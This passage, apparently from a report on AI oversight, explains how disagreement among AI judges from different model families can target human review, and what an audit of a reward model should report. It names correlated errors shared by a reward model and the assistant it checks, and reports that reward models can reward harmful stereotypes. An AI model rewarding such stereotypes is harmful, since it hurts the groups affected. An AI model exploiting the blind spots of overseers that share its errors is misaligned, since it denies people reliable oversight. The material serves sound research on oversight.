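Human checking takes less work if people look mainly at the answers on which overseers from different families disagree. In Kohli's results, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 items. Their majority was right on 63.1 percent of those, which leaves about 251 errors, compared with 29 among the 319 items on which all nine agreed. People who checked every disagreement would therefore review 68 percent of the items and see 90 percent of the panel's errors. Two or three judges would disagree less often, so people would have fewer items to check but would miss more errors.

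Every judge shares the 29 remaining errors, so no rule based on disagreement can find them. Developers should also have people check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts. At an error rate of 9.1 percent, a sample of 100 would contain about nine errors, enough to show that unanimous verdicts can be wrong. Based on the cost estimates above, having three people check each of the 681 disagreements and 100 unanimous verdicts would cost about $2,000 to $2,900.

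These figures treat the majority view of 100 people as correct, and three people would make more mistakes than a group that size. The checkers should not see the models' verdicts first, because people tend to adopt suggestions.

### What an audit could report

An audit of a reward model should begin by identifying the exact base model, whether it was only pretrained or also instruction-tuned, and whether any tuning included preference data. It should give the same details for the assistant that the reward model will train or check. If the two share a base, the auditor should measure how strongly their errors correlate on questions with known answers. For a panel of overseers, Kohli recommends reporting the effective number of votes and treating the results with caution if that number is less than half the number of judges, as it was for all of Kohli's own panels.

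The auditor should then train a second reward model on the same preference data, using a base from another model family, and repeat both runs with new seeds. The audit should report how often the two reward models choose different answers to the same prompt, compared with how often a new seed alone changes the choice. It should report this separately for subjects such as math, safety and questions of value, because an overall average can hide large differences. Goel and colleagues urge developers to publish models' answers to individual questions. Publishing a reward model's individual scores would likewise let others check for shared errors.

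The audit should also report marker results, including those for markers that showed no effect. Each result should come with evidence that people are indifferent to the marker and that the result is consistent across repeated training runs.

Finally, auditors should compare the reward model's scores with human ratings of the same answers. They should report who the raters were, how many rated each answer and whether they could have used AI tools. They should also report agreement separately for different groups of raters. Elle found that reward models align poorly with several demographic groups and can reward harmful stereotypes, and a high average agreement could hide both problems.
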